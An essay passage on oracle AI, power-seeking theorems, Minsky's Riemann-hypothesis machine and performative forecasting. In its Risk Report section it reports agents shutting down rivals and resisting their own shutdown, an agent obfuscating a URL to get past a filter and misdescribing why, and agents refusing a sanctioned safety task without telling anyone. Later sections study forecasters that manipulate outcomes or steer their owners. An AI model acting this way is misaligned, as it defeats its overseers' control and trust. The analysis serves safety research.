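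The competitive pressure seems real. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are already trying to make their systems act as agents because users want it.

This pressure doesn't show that owners are bound to give in. A forum author who signs as Steve argues in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* that it is a reason for restrictions. However useful a safe AI becomes, he reasons, somebody will always be able to get more out of a less safe one, so society will eventually have to forbid something. He thinks a rule that advanced AIs may do nothing except put pixels on a screen would be simpler to check than a rule about how much freedom is too much. Steve later added a note saying that the post has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking, but the point about checking is still a good one. However, this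 rule would keep AI out of laboratories, where extra freedom is most valuable.

### Whether most goals favour seeking power

Some researchers have tried to show that a capable system would seek power whatever question its owners gave it. This claim applies instrumental convergence to power in general. If it were true, the details of the battery would hardly matter.

The best-known theorem comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They treat a system as moving between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward, and they define the power of a state *s* as:

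Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V\* is the total reward the system can collect from there on if it always makes the best choice. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is an average over all the reward functions the system might have. Power in this sense is how well the system can expect to do from a state when nobody knows what its goal will be.

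Suppose a system can either let its owner switch it off for good or enter a laboratory, where it will settle on battery research or cancer research. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The entrance to the laboratory has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

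The theorem compares choices by shuffling the same values among the outcomes. The values 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the best outcome is in the laboratory. More generally, if the futures available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another, the first choice is better under at least as many shufflings as the second is. Being switched off leaves only one future, so avoiding it is better under most shufflings. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that such systems will tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

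Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that shuffling a system's values reveals little about how it will behave. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her creates many more shufflings in which he commits a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. A system's values come from learning, so predicting them requires looking at what it learned and how.

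He also shows that the theorem can support the opposite conclusion if the single switched-off state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shufflings favour going in, so designers could make a system safe by telling it about Dreamland. But a sophisticated system would presumably see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off. The number of states would then be a poor guide to its choices, and the original argument relied on that number.

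In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random. In a one-off decision, it is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. He does find three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. None of these is a bias towards acquiring resources as such.

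Even a real bias may not make an act likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably choose neither. Gallow also distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. A superintelligence that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

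The result about pairs of options is less reassuring than it may sound, because many plans can have the same first step. Suppose that ten plans are equally likely to be the best and that nine of them begin with getting into a laboratory. Then there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins that way. Gallow's bias towards later choices arises similarly. In one of his examples, the system can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and only one plan takes today's prize, while all the others begin by waiting. We can't learn from a theorem about random desires how many real plans pass through a laboratory, or what it takes to get in.

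The laboratory argument doesn't depend on most of this, because its goal isn't random. The owner chose a question that requires experiments. Gallow's point about the drawbacks and risks of pursuit still applies, which is why the table includes effort and resistance. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, and that the idea is more likely to predict what AI systems do if they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In the table, such a system would be a tool that nobody could resist, so its chance of success would stay at 80%.

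Thorstad's other main objection is more of a problem for the argument, because it concerns scruples. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. A system would have to be almost indifferent to such things to disempower people for the sake of an experiment.

To see whether language models are like that, he asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, as in Russell's story. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering.

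The exchange suggests that a model trained on human writing needn't treat a one-line instruction as the only thing that matters. It is weaker evidence about how a model would behave during months of laboratory work, when nobody would be asking it whether to take the harmful option. Barnett and Gillen are much more pessimistic than Thorstad about training. They accept that a system might want to solve one problem and then nothing else, but they doubt that developers can control its goals well enough to ensure this, especially for a problem as ambitious as curing cancer. They also expect a capable system to find ways around simple prohibitions. A ban on false statements, for instance, still allows it to mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. But they don't claim that such a system must use any means necessary, and they accept that it could have constraints that hold.

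### Laboratories that owners hand over

*GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a project in which the owners of a laboratory simply connected an AI to it. OpenAI linked its model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way to make a protein from a mixture of ingredients taken from cells, instead of in living cells. The ingredients affect each other in ways that are very hard to work out by reasoning. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

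Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. They count 29,527 different mixtures over six months, while OpenAI reports more than 36,000, and both numbers are far more than a person could manage by hand.

In the terms of the table, asking had become easy for GPT-5, and it asked when it lacked something. In its notes on its experiments, it suggested so many extra ingredients that the staff had it rank them, and then they bought the ones that were commercially available. Several of these ended up in the best mixtures. Most of the enzymes it suggested could not be bought, so it went without them. It also reported that identical mixtures were giving very different results, and the staff changed some of the stock solutions to make the robots'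 measurements more precise.

The owners also gave GPT-5 more freedom as the project went on. It had no internet access for the first three rounds. Before the fourth, they gave it the internet, a computer, data analysis software, a paper describing the previous record, and more detailed laboratory results. Costs then fell sharply and the amount of protein rose, as Gwern would predict. But the staff had also improved the DNA and the cell extract by then, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the extra freedom.

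GPT-5 could take only a narrow set of actions. A program checked every design before the robots ran it, and accepted only those that fitted a fixed format and kept the volume of each ingredient within set limits. People prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. OpenAI acknowledges that the work covered only one protein and one production system, and that improving the procedures and handling the ingredients required human oversight. Buntz (2026) points out in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the AI was not responsible for all of the gains.

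The project shows that an AI can come to direct a laboratory through an ordinary business partnership, and a tool that already has the equipment has no reason to fight anyone for it. The owners mostly granted GPT-5's requests, so the project does not test whether it would have tried to take control if they had refused.

But the owners can still end the work, and whether the tool would have a reason to prevent that depends on the period over which it is scored. The Ginkgo project stopped after six rounds. A system scored separately on each round would lose nothing by stopping there, but one scored on the lowest cost it ever reached would do better if the experiments continued.

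## The machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis

Finding a mathematical proof, unlike designing a better battery, requires no experiments. A system asked for one can do all the work by calculation, so the most useful thing for it to take is more computers. This is the basis of a thought experiment usually credited to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. In it, a machine is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was for a long time the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

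The Riemann hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, is a complex number with real part 1/2. If it is true, the number of primes up to X never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of X.

In Minsky's story, people set a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that will help. The machine is not hostile to people, but they are using materials and electricity that it could use for the proof.

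Yudkowsky discussed a larger version in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), in which the machine kills humanity by turning all the matter in the solar system into computronium, matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Bostrom used the same version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. LessWrong tells a similar story about an oracle that converts everything outside its box into hardware, but doesn't specify the question.

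Early discussions offered two accounts of what goes wrong. In one, a sub-goal destroys the goal it was meant to serve. People want the proof because it would be useful or interesting to them, so a machine that kills them to get it defeats the purpose. The other compares the request to a contract with the devil, in which someone gets exactly what they asked for. The other party may be malicious, or it may follow its orders to the letter, as Minsky's machine does, like the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend.

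### What the story assumes

The machine's goal is to find a proof, with no limit on effort, so it has no reason to use only the computers it already has. Even finding a proof might not stop it, because a machine that maximizes its certainty that the proof is correct can always build another computer to check it again.

The machine can also affect the outside world. Without that ability, it might calculate that power stations and chip factories would be useful, but it could not act on that conclusion.

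The story also assumes that more computing power always helps, which is true only in a weak sense. Suppose the machine wrote out every possible text, using twenty-six letters and a space, and checked whether each was a proof. Every extra character multiplies the number of texts by 27, so a computer a trillion times faster could search texts only about eight characters longer. A machine with a cleverer method would gain more, though nobody could say beforehand how much. But if the machine's goal included no penalty for effort, it would still take over the planet to raise its chance of success by one in a million.

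Finally, the machine values nothing else, not even the people who asked for the proof. A machine that cared about them even moderately would not sacrifice them for one chance in a million.

Minsky's scenario, in which a machine given a mathematics problem ends the world, depends on all four assumptions, but relaxing one doesn't necessarily make the machine harmless. For example, a machine with a generous limit on effort might take over one data centre and nothing else.

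### Claude's first attempt

In August 2026, Anthropic made a request similar to Minsky's when it asked an unreleased research version of its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, people offered it little but encouragement. Claude split the work among 60 sub-agents and tried 650 ideas that failed.

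Claude improved a known result on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis but did not prove the hypothesis itself. It then volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

The questioner in the battery exchange expected roughly this from an oracle that couldn't solve its problem. This also fits the earlier point about partial credit, since Claude evidently treated a lesser theorem as worth having.

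### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. The proof also covers the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's note on their work. The argument is based on a method that the mathematician Stepanov used on a simpler related problem. His method uses polynomials that have the same zero several times, as (x − 1)³ does at x = 1. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition.

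Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. This led them to imitate the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which carry certain functions from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, so primes up to a million would need a chain of about a thousand. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

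Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone, since Alpöge steered the work for months. The failed attempt in August gives this argument some support. But that attempt used a research version of Claude, and in October OpenAI published related results that Alpöge's timeline takes as its starting point, so Alpöge's guidance was not the only thing that had changed. His guidance also matters for the comparison with Minsky's story, because he knew the subject, chose what to try next and could stop at any stage, whereas Minsky's machine decides for itself how to pursue the proof.

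### Checking seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof in Lean rather than publishing it as a paper. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Volunteers counted 175,187 files in the archive, containing about 17 million lines without a single comment and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). An English version that Alpöge drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), he called it an "unreadable travesty of 'slop.'" He hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

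People worry about oracles partly because they might give answers that even a co-author can't fully follow. Yudkowsky's argument about planners depended on this problem. He argued that if nobody can check a plan, the system has to choose what to tell people about it. With a formal proof, people don't have to rely on Claude's explanation. They need to understand the final statement and trust the program that checks the steps, which either accepts or rejects the proof, however long it is.

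Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the proof on the day of the announcement. He writes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But the verdicts came from ordinary proof-checking programs, including some that other people wrote independently of Lean's own kernel.

The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib before Alpöge began. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's version and not an easier one with the same name. Several checkers then accepted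 the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have affected them. Nobody had accused Claude of hiding any, but anyone who feared that an oracle's reply might do something other than answer the question would want the same precaution.

### How much computing it took

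Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing he and Claude used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) criticizes this omission, arguing that the amount is central to understanding how the proof was possible. Knowing the amount would also help test Minsky's third assumption. If Claude needed only a modest number of computers, the Riemann hypothesis was a poor example of a problem that would make a machine want a planet's worth of hardware.

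The nearest public comparison suggests that the amount was large. TechSpot reports that in September 2026 OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. Even that much computing is a minute share of the world's total.

Few people expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that a proof with AI assistance might come in 2050, and a week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected it in 2035. Minsky's story had probably encouraged people to think of the hypothesis as a problem for a superintelligence. The efficiency argument, however, depends on how hard a question is for the system answering it, and people turned out to be bad at guessing that.

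### Four thousand questions, mostly one prompt each

Alpöge's work with Claude was a long collaboration, while OpenAI's exercise the previous month was closer to simple question-answering. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 papers that the model had written.

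Counts of the results vary. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises coverage by Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, who counted 377 results, most of them from one prompt. Williams counts 706. Even if the higher count is right, OpenAI published nothing on more than four-fifths of the problems.

Those failures bear on Minsky's argument more directly than the successes do. A machine whose only goal is a proof has a strong reason to seek more computers until it finds one, and afterward would need them only to check its work. The model must have failed to find a proof thousands of times during the October run.

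A model can do a lot of work from a single prompt, since it can go on reasoning for a long time. But the owner still chose the question and the model returned a text, as the battery questioner wanted. If the model had no way to get more hardware, its failures could only produce a blank page or a wrong proof. People could then use its successes however they liked. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins with one of these successes, a result about Stepanov's method.

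### Why the proof does not settle the argument

Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over Earth's resources to build more computers. Claude proved the hypothesis without doing this, but that doesn't show Minsky was wrong, because his conclusion depends on assumptions that mostly didn't hold in Claude's case.

Claude's effort was limited because Anthropic and Alpöge decided how much computing to provide and how long to continue. Claude also had much less reason to act in the outside world, since writing Lean code and having a program check it requires little beyond computers, which Anthropic has in large numbers. If Claude needed more of them, asking (in the terms of the laboratory example) was easy, because it was working with an employee of the company who badly wanted the proof and could make the request on its behalf.

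Claude also doesn't seem to care about only one thing. Anthropic trains it to follow a constitution, a document that sets out how it should behave, and in August it settled for handing over a partial result. The remaining assumption, that more computing helps, probably held, since AI companies would be unlikely to spend millions of dollars on a single problem if it didn't.

So Minsky's argument doesn't predict a catastrophe in the case of the November proof. The proof shows that people can get an extraordinarily hard answer from an AI without creating his machine, which some readers of the story may have doubted. It provides very little evidence about what would happen if somebody did create it.

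Some made-up numbers illustrate how little one case can prove. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that systems like Claude never grab resources and that they do so on one hard problem in twenty. If a system completes one proof without grabbing resources, the observer should lower the probability of the second possibility from 50% to about 49%. After a hundred such problems, the probability would be less than 1%. Both calculations assume that the system had a chance to grab resources. If it had none, a dangerous system and a safe one would behave alike, and even 4,000 problems would leave the probability at 50%.

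Commentators disagree about what the proof means more broadly, and their disagreement depends on the second assumption. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the real world, and that this order is lucky for safety. He also says the order was a coincidence, since AI companies are also training their models for autonomy. If he is right, the period in which a system can answer such questions but cannot easily seize anything may be short.

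Yudkowsky is much less optimistic. In remarks Mowshowitz quotes, he compares the proof to a company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade. He expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Williams allows that Yudkowsky may be right, but adds that the ability to solve mathematics problems may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. None of the three treats the absence of a catastrophe in November as a test of what a more autonomous system would do.

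### Agents that shut down their rivals

A small version of Minsky's story took place by accident in 2026. Anthropic described it in its August Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models might pose. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) carried a summary titled *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* ("Anthropic: Its Agents Attack Their Own Kind and Hide Traces of Their Violations", 2026).

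Anthropic set several agents running its model Mythos 5 to solve mathematics problems, and unintentionally put them in an environment where they shared files, tools and a limited number of API calls. The agents were working independently, and each call one made left fewer for the rest. Anthropic observed agents shutting down others that shared their resources while trying to avoid being shut down themselves. It did not say how they shut the others down.

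Here the resources were within reach, and each rival that stopped left more for the rest. Avoiding shutdown also fits the argument, since a switched-off agent can't finish its mathematics. No one had asked for either behaviour, and both are very small-scale examples of the sub-goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

What the agents did is far less extreme than turning a planet into computers. They shut down other programs, which programmers routinely do when a program is using up a shared machine. A model that has learned from a great deal of programmers' work might do the same without any general drive to acquire resources. Nothing in the episode suggests that the agents would have treated a person this way. Their attempts to avoid being shut down are harder to explain as routine programming practice, although an agent might protect its work from a rival and still stop when its owner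 told it to.

Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was consistent with a model taking destructive action to achieve a goal that people had set. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those whose behaviour departs seriously from what people intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, not to the mathematics agents.

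Minsky's machine has no secret ambition of its own. Its owners gave it the goal, and the harm comes from how it pursues it. So it is only limited reassurance that the agents were also pursuing a goal that people had set. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism in a review of the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*. He accepts that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low, if that means only active catastrophes, but he worries that Anthropic takes too much comfort from the misbehaviour being in service of goals. He also objects that its main analysis of misalignment concentrates on intentional harm and neglects harm that an AI causes incidentally while pursuing something else, which is the only kind in Minsky's story.

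Another episode in the summary bears on Minsky's second assumption. Anthropic asked a Mythos 5 agent to extract data from a public web page but forbade it to use the internet. When a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent split the address into pieces so that the filter would not recognise it, and tried again. In its written reasoning, the agent called this second request a harmless test of the connection, but Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal processing indicated that it was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction. Minsky's assumption is therefore hard to rule out by instruction alone, even when the task is trivial.

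The other episode counts against his fourth assumption. Anthropic asked a group of agents to find training data that would make a model misbehave and that human reviewers would probably miss. After three days, a supervisor noticed the work was going slowly. One agent had written in the group's shared notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others had followed its example and refused to continue.

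A system that pursued only its task would have continued. Anthropic nevertheless called the refusal concerning and warned that such behaviour could cause more serious problems if it became widespread. The company had a legitimate reason to want the data, and its agents had stopped work without telling anyone outside their group.

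## The forecaster whose answers change what happens

A forecast, unlike a mathematical proof, can turn out right or wrong because people have read it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank runs out of cash. If the AI announces a 90% chance of a run and readers trust it, they will rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may fail even if it was sound before the forecast.

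This is a self-fulfilling prediction, a forecast that helps bring about what it forecasts. *Performative Power in Science* traces the bank example to the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about it in 1948. Machine learning researchers use a wider term, performative prediction, for forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the term.

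Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. Policymakers order social distancing only if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast of 90% then leads to few infections and a forecast of 10% leads to many, so no forecast can be right. The problem is that the policymakers' response changes abruptly at 50%. If the true chance changes gradually with the forecast, at least one forecast will match the chance that results from it.

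It is still unclear how much a public forecast changes behaviour, as *Price as Focal Point* (2026) acknowledges in its analysis of prediction markets. The paper argues that the effect depends on whether people find the forecast credible and whether it lasts long enough to become common knowledge. An oracle with a good record whose answers were published in a newspaper would probably meet both conditions.

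### Influence without extra effort

According to the efficiency argument, an oracle would not manipulate people because manipulation takes more work than answering. But a forecaster has to announce some number, and depositors will react to whatever it announces. Announcing "90%" takes no more work than announcing "10%", so the forecaster doesn't face that trade-off.

Ignoring its readers' reactions would save the forecaster a little computing power but make its answer worse. The question is about what depositors will do, and the depositors read the newspaper.

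The oracle's horizon can't end with its answer, as with the battery that the owner has to test before grading it. This is true of every question about the future, and such questions are a large part of what people would want an oracle for.

### Why an honest forecast can get the worst score

Suppose that when the oracle announces a chance *p* of a run on Bank A, the true chance becomes:

f(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

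Announcing a probability of 0 leaves a 10% chance of a run, and announcing 1 raises it to 90%. If the chance rises linearly in between, an announced probability *p* is accurate only if *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty because it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out.

Suppose also that the owner scores the oracle by squared error, so that lower is better. The error is (1 − *p*)² if there is a run and *p*² if there isn't. The expected error is therefore f(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − f(*p*))*p*², which can be rearranged as:

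f(*p*)(1 − f(*p*)) + (*p* − f(*p*))²

Here f(*p*)(1 − f(*p*)) measures how uncertain the event is, and (*p* − f(*p*))² measures how badly the forecast misstates the chance.

| Announced chance | True chance | Error from uncertainty | Error from misstatement | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.148 | 0.006 | 0.154 |
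| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Announcing 1 instead of 0.5 adds 0.01 to the expected error because it misstates the chance by ten percentage points, but it also reduces it by 0.16 because it makes the event much easier to predict. For Bank A, the expected error simplifies to 0.1 + 0.6*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5, the only honest forecast.

An oracle that minimises its expected error will therefore announce 0 or 1, even if it has no goal concerning banks. Both announcements score equally well, so the score gives it no reason to prefer the one that protects the bank. If it announces 1, the chance of a run will be 90%, whereas an honest forecast would have left it at 50%.

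Bank A's depositors are very impressionable, since raising the announced chance by ten points raises the true chance by eight. If the honest forecast were still 50% but a ten-point change in the announcement moved the true chance by less than five points, the oracle would score best by being honest. Weak influence does not guarantee honesty, though. Suppose the only honest forecast is 70% and a ten-point change in the announcement moves the true chance by three points. The oracle then scores best by announcing 85%, which makes the true chance 74.5%. This overstates the true chance by 10.5 points but reduces the oracle's expected error from 0.210 to 0.201.

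### Two forecasts that would both come true

For the newspaper's bank, here called Bank B, Oesterheld and colleagues use a formula with more than one fixed point:

f(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

If the forecaster announced 10%, 60% or 90%, that number would be the true probability. The expected squared error is 0.24 for the 60% forecast and 0.09 for each of the other two. The 10% and 90% forecasts are equally honest and accurate, but the bank would probably survive after one and fail after the other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that in such cases even a purely predictive AI can, in effect, freely choose which prophecy to give.

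The choice would be hard to detect from the oracle's record. If it announced 90% for every bank like this one, about nine in ten would have runs, as predicted. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* remarks that a true prediction is hard to fault and a streak of them is even harder. A good record would also lead more people to act on the next forecast.

The tie holds only among honest forecasts. By the same formula, announcing 100% makes the true chance of a run 94.6% and the expected error 0.054, the lowest of any announcement. An oracle that optimized only its score would therefore announce 100%, making a run very likely.

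The owner could tell the oracle to choose whichever forecast is better for people. With a bank this would be easy, but on many questions people disagree about which outcome is better. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* objects that somebody would then have to give the system the right values, which is the problem oracles were supposed to avoid.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, instead proposes removing the oracle's choice of answer by having it report a range, calculated by a rule its designers fix in advance. For a simple question, if people react to a range no more extremely than to the numbers inside it, one end of the range is the chance of the event when the oracle gives no answer. The other end is the self-fulfilling forecast reached by starting from that chance and repeatedly calculating what the chance would be if the oracle announced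 the latest figure.

If Bank B has a 30% chance of a run without a forecast, announcing 30% would lower it to 24.6%, announcing 24.6% would lower it to about 19.5%, and repeating this would bring the figure down to 10%. The oracle would therefore report "10% to 30%". That range leaves out 90%, which would also come true if announced. Heitzig offers another rule that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but for Bank B it gives "10% to 90%", which would not help a depositor much.

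### Incentive and ability in a diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Tom Everitt and three colleagues at DeepMind, describes a way to find problems like this before anyone builds the system. The method starts with a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means the first affects the second.

For a question-answering system, the diagram contains the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. The question affects the answer, and the answer affects the world because people read it. All three affect the reward, because the system earns it when its answer turns out to be correct.

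The system has an incentive to influence something if controlling it would raise the highest reward the system can expect. Everitt and his colleagues proved that this incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows in the diagram still leads from that thing to the reward after they remove any arrow that brings the system information it has no use for. An arrow runs from the world to the reward, so a question-answering system can have an incentive to influence the world.

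The arrows leading away from the system's answer determine whether it can act on the incentive. One of them goes to the world, so the system has the ability as well as the incentive, and a self-fulfilling forecast needs both.

An oracle can have an incentive to influence events but no means of doing so, and the reverse is also possible. An oracle asked about last year's rainfall is much like a gambler in the stands, who has an incentive to make a horse run faster but no way to do it. A system that writes proofs for a computer to check may change the world a great deal through its answers, but it gains nothing from the changes if its reward depends only on whether the proof passes. Designers can therefore look for a way to remove either the incentive or the means. Stuart Armstrong removed the incentive in his counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on occasions when nobody reads its answer.

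The diagrams show where an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. A forecast that everybody ignores has the same diagram as one that can cause a bank run. The method also assumes that the system makes whatever decision will earn the most reward, which a trained system may not do.

### Looking for a better scoring rule

Squared error is an example of a proper scoring rule. A forecaster scored by such a rule gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, as long as the forecast can't affect the event. The logarithmic rule is also proper, and developers use it with the sign reversed to train language models to predict text. Oesterheld and colleagues investigated whether any proper rule keeps forecasters honest when their forecasts do affect the event.

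A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest report gets the best score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. But when the forecast can affect the outcome, there are provably situations, for every such rule, in which the only honest forecast scores worse than a dishonest one. These situations don't seem to be rare. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

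For yes-or-no questions, a special scoring rule offers a partial solution. If the owner knows a limit on how strongly forecasts can move the event, the rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the owner likes. But the penalty for the same mistake then has to vary enormously. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake when the chance is near two-thirds and only a few cents when it is near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with this guarantee has this kind of drawback. Bank B would still be in trouble, because when several forecasts would come true, the special rule favours either the highest or the lowest.

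No proper rule can give the same guarantee for questions with three or more possible outcomes. Some error always remains, and when forecasts have only a little influence, the smallest error a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen effects of the forecast on those outcomes. They scored forecasts with a rule equivalent to squared error. In 948 completed runs, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it brought about and 0.15 away from the honest forecast, measured as a distance across all five probabilities. All the effects were linear, like Bank A's, so these figures are at best a first estimate for more realistic cases.

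### Forecasts for each possible decision

The owner can also ask what would happen under each decision it might make. A central bank might ask how likely a bank run is if it guarantees deposits and how likely one is if it doesn't. If the forecast can affect the chance of a run only by influencing that decision, it can't change either probability, because each already assumes a decision.

But the central bank will use the answers to make its decision, and the forecaster can gain by steering that decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains the problem with an example that works like this. Suppose a loan would give a failing bank a 50% chance of survival and a merger would give it 25%. If the oracle reports these chances, the owner chooses the loan, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.25. If the oracle claims that the loan has only a 20% chance, the owner chooses the merger.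 The merger's result is easier to predict, so the expected error falls to 0.1875. The false forecast about the loan is never tested because the owner doesn't try it.

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each on how much better it does than the others. The merger makes forecasting easier for all of them, so none gains an advantage by causing it. Hudson proved that honest forecasts are then in equilibrium, although the proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

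Hudson also trained small neural networks to predict which of eight outcomes would follow from each of eight actions. A simulated owner used the predictions to choose an action, favouring actions with better predicted results. Hudson designed the training to account for how each prediction changed the owner's choice. Networks scored on their own became more accurate about the actions the owner took, but their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply after an early improvement, and the owner's results stopped getting better. Networks in competition continued to improve on both kinds of accuracy, and so did the owner's results.

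In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer the owner. Competition between two different predictions from the same network reduced the steering faster than training in which predictions had no effect on the choice. These experiments show that networks can learn to steer people's decisions when training rewards it, and that changing the score can prevent this. They don't show how often ordinary training would reward steering, because Hudson built that reward into the experiments.

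### An oracle that ignores its own effects

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* proposes aiming for a "consequence-blind" oracle, one that chooses its forecast without considering the forecast's effects. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it has no reason to make events more predictable.

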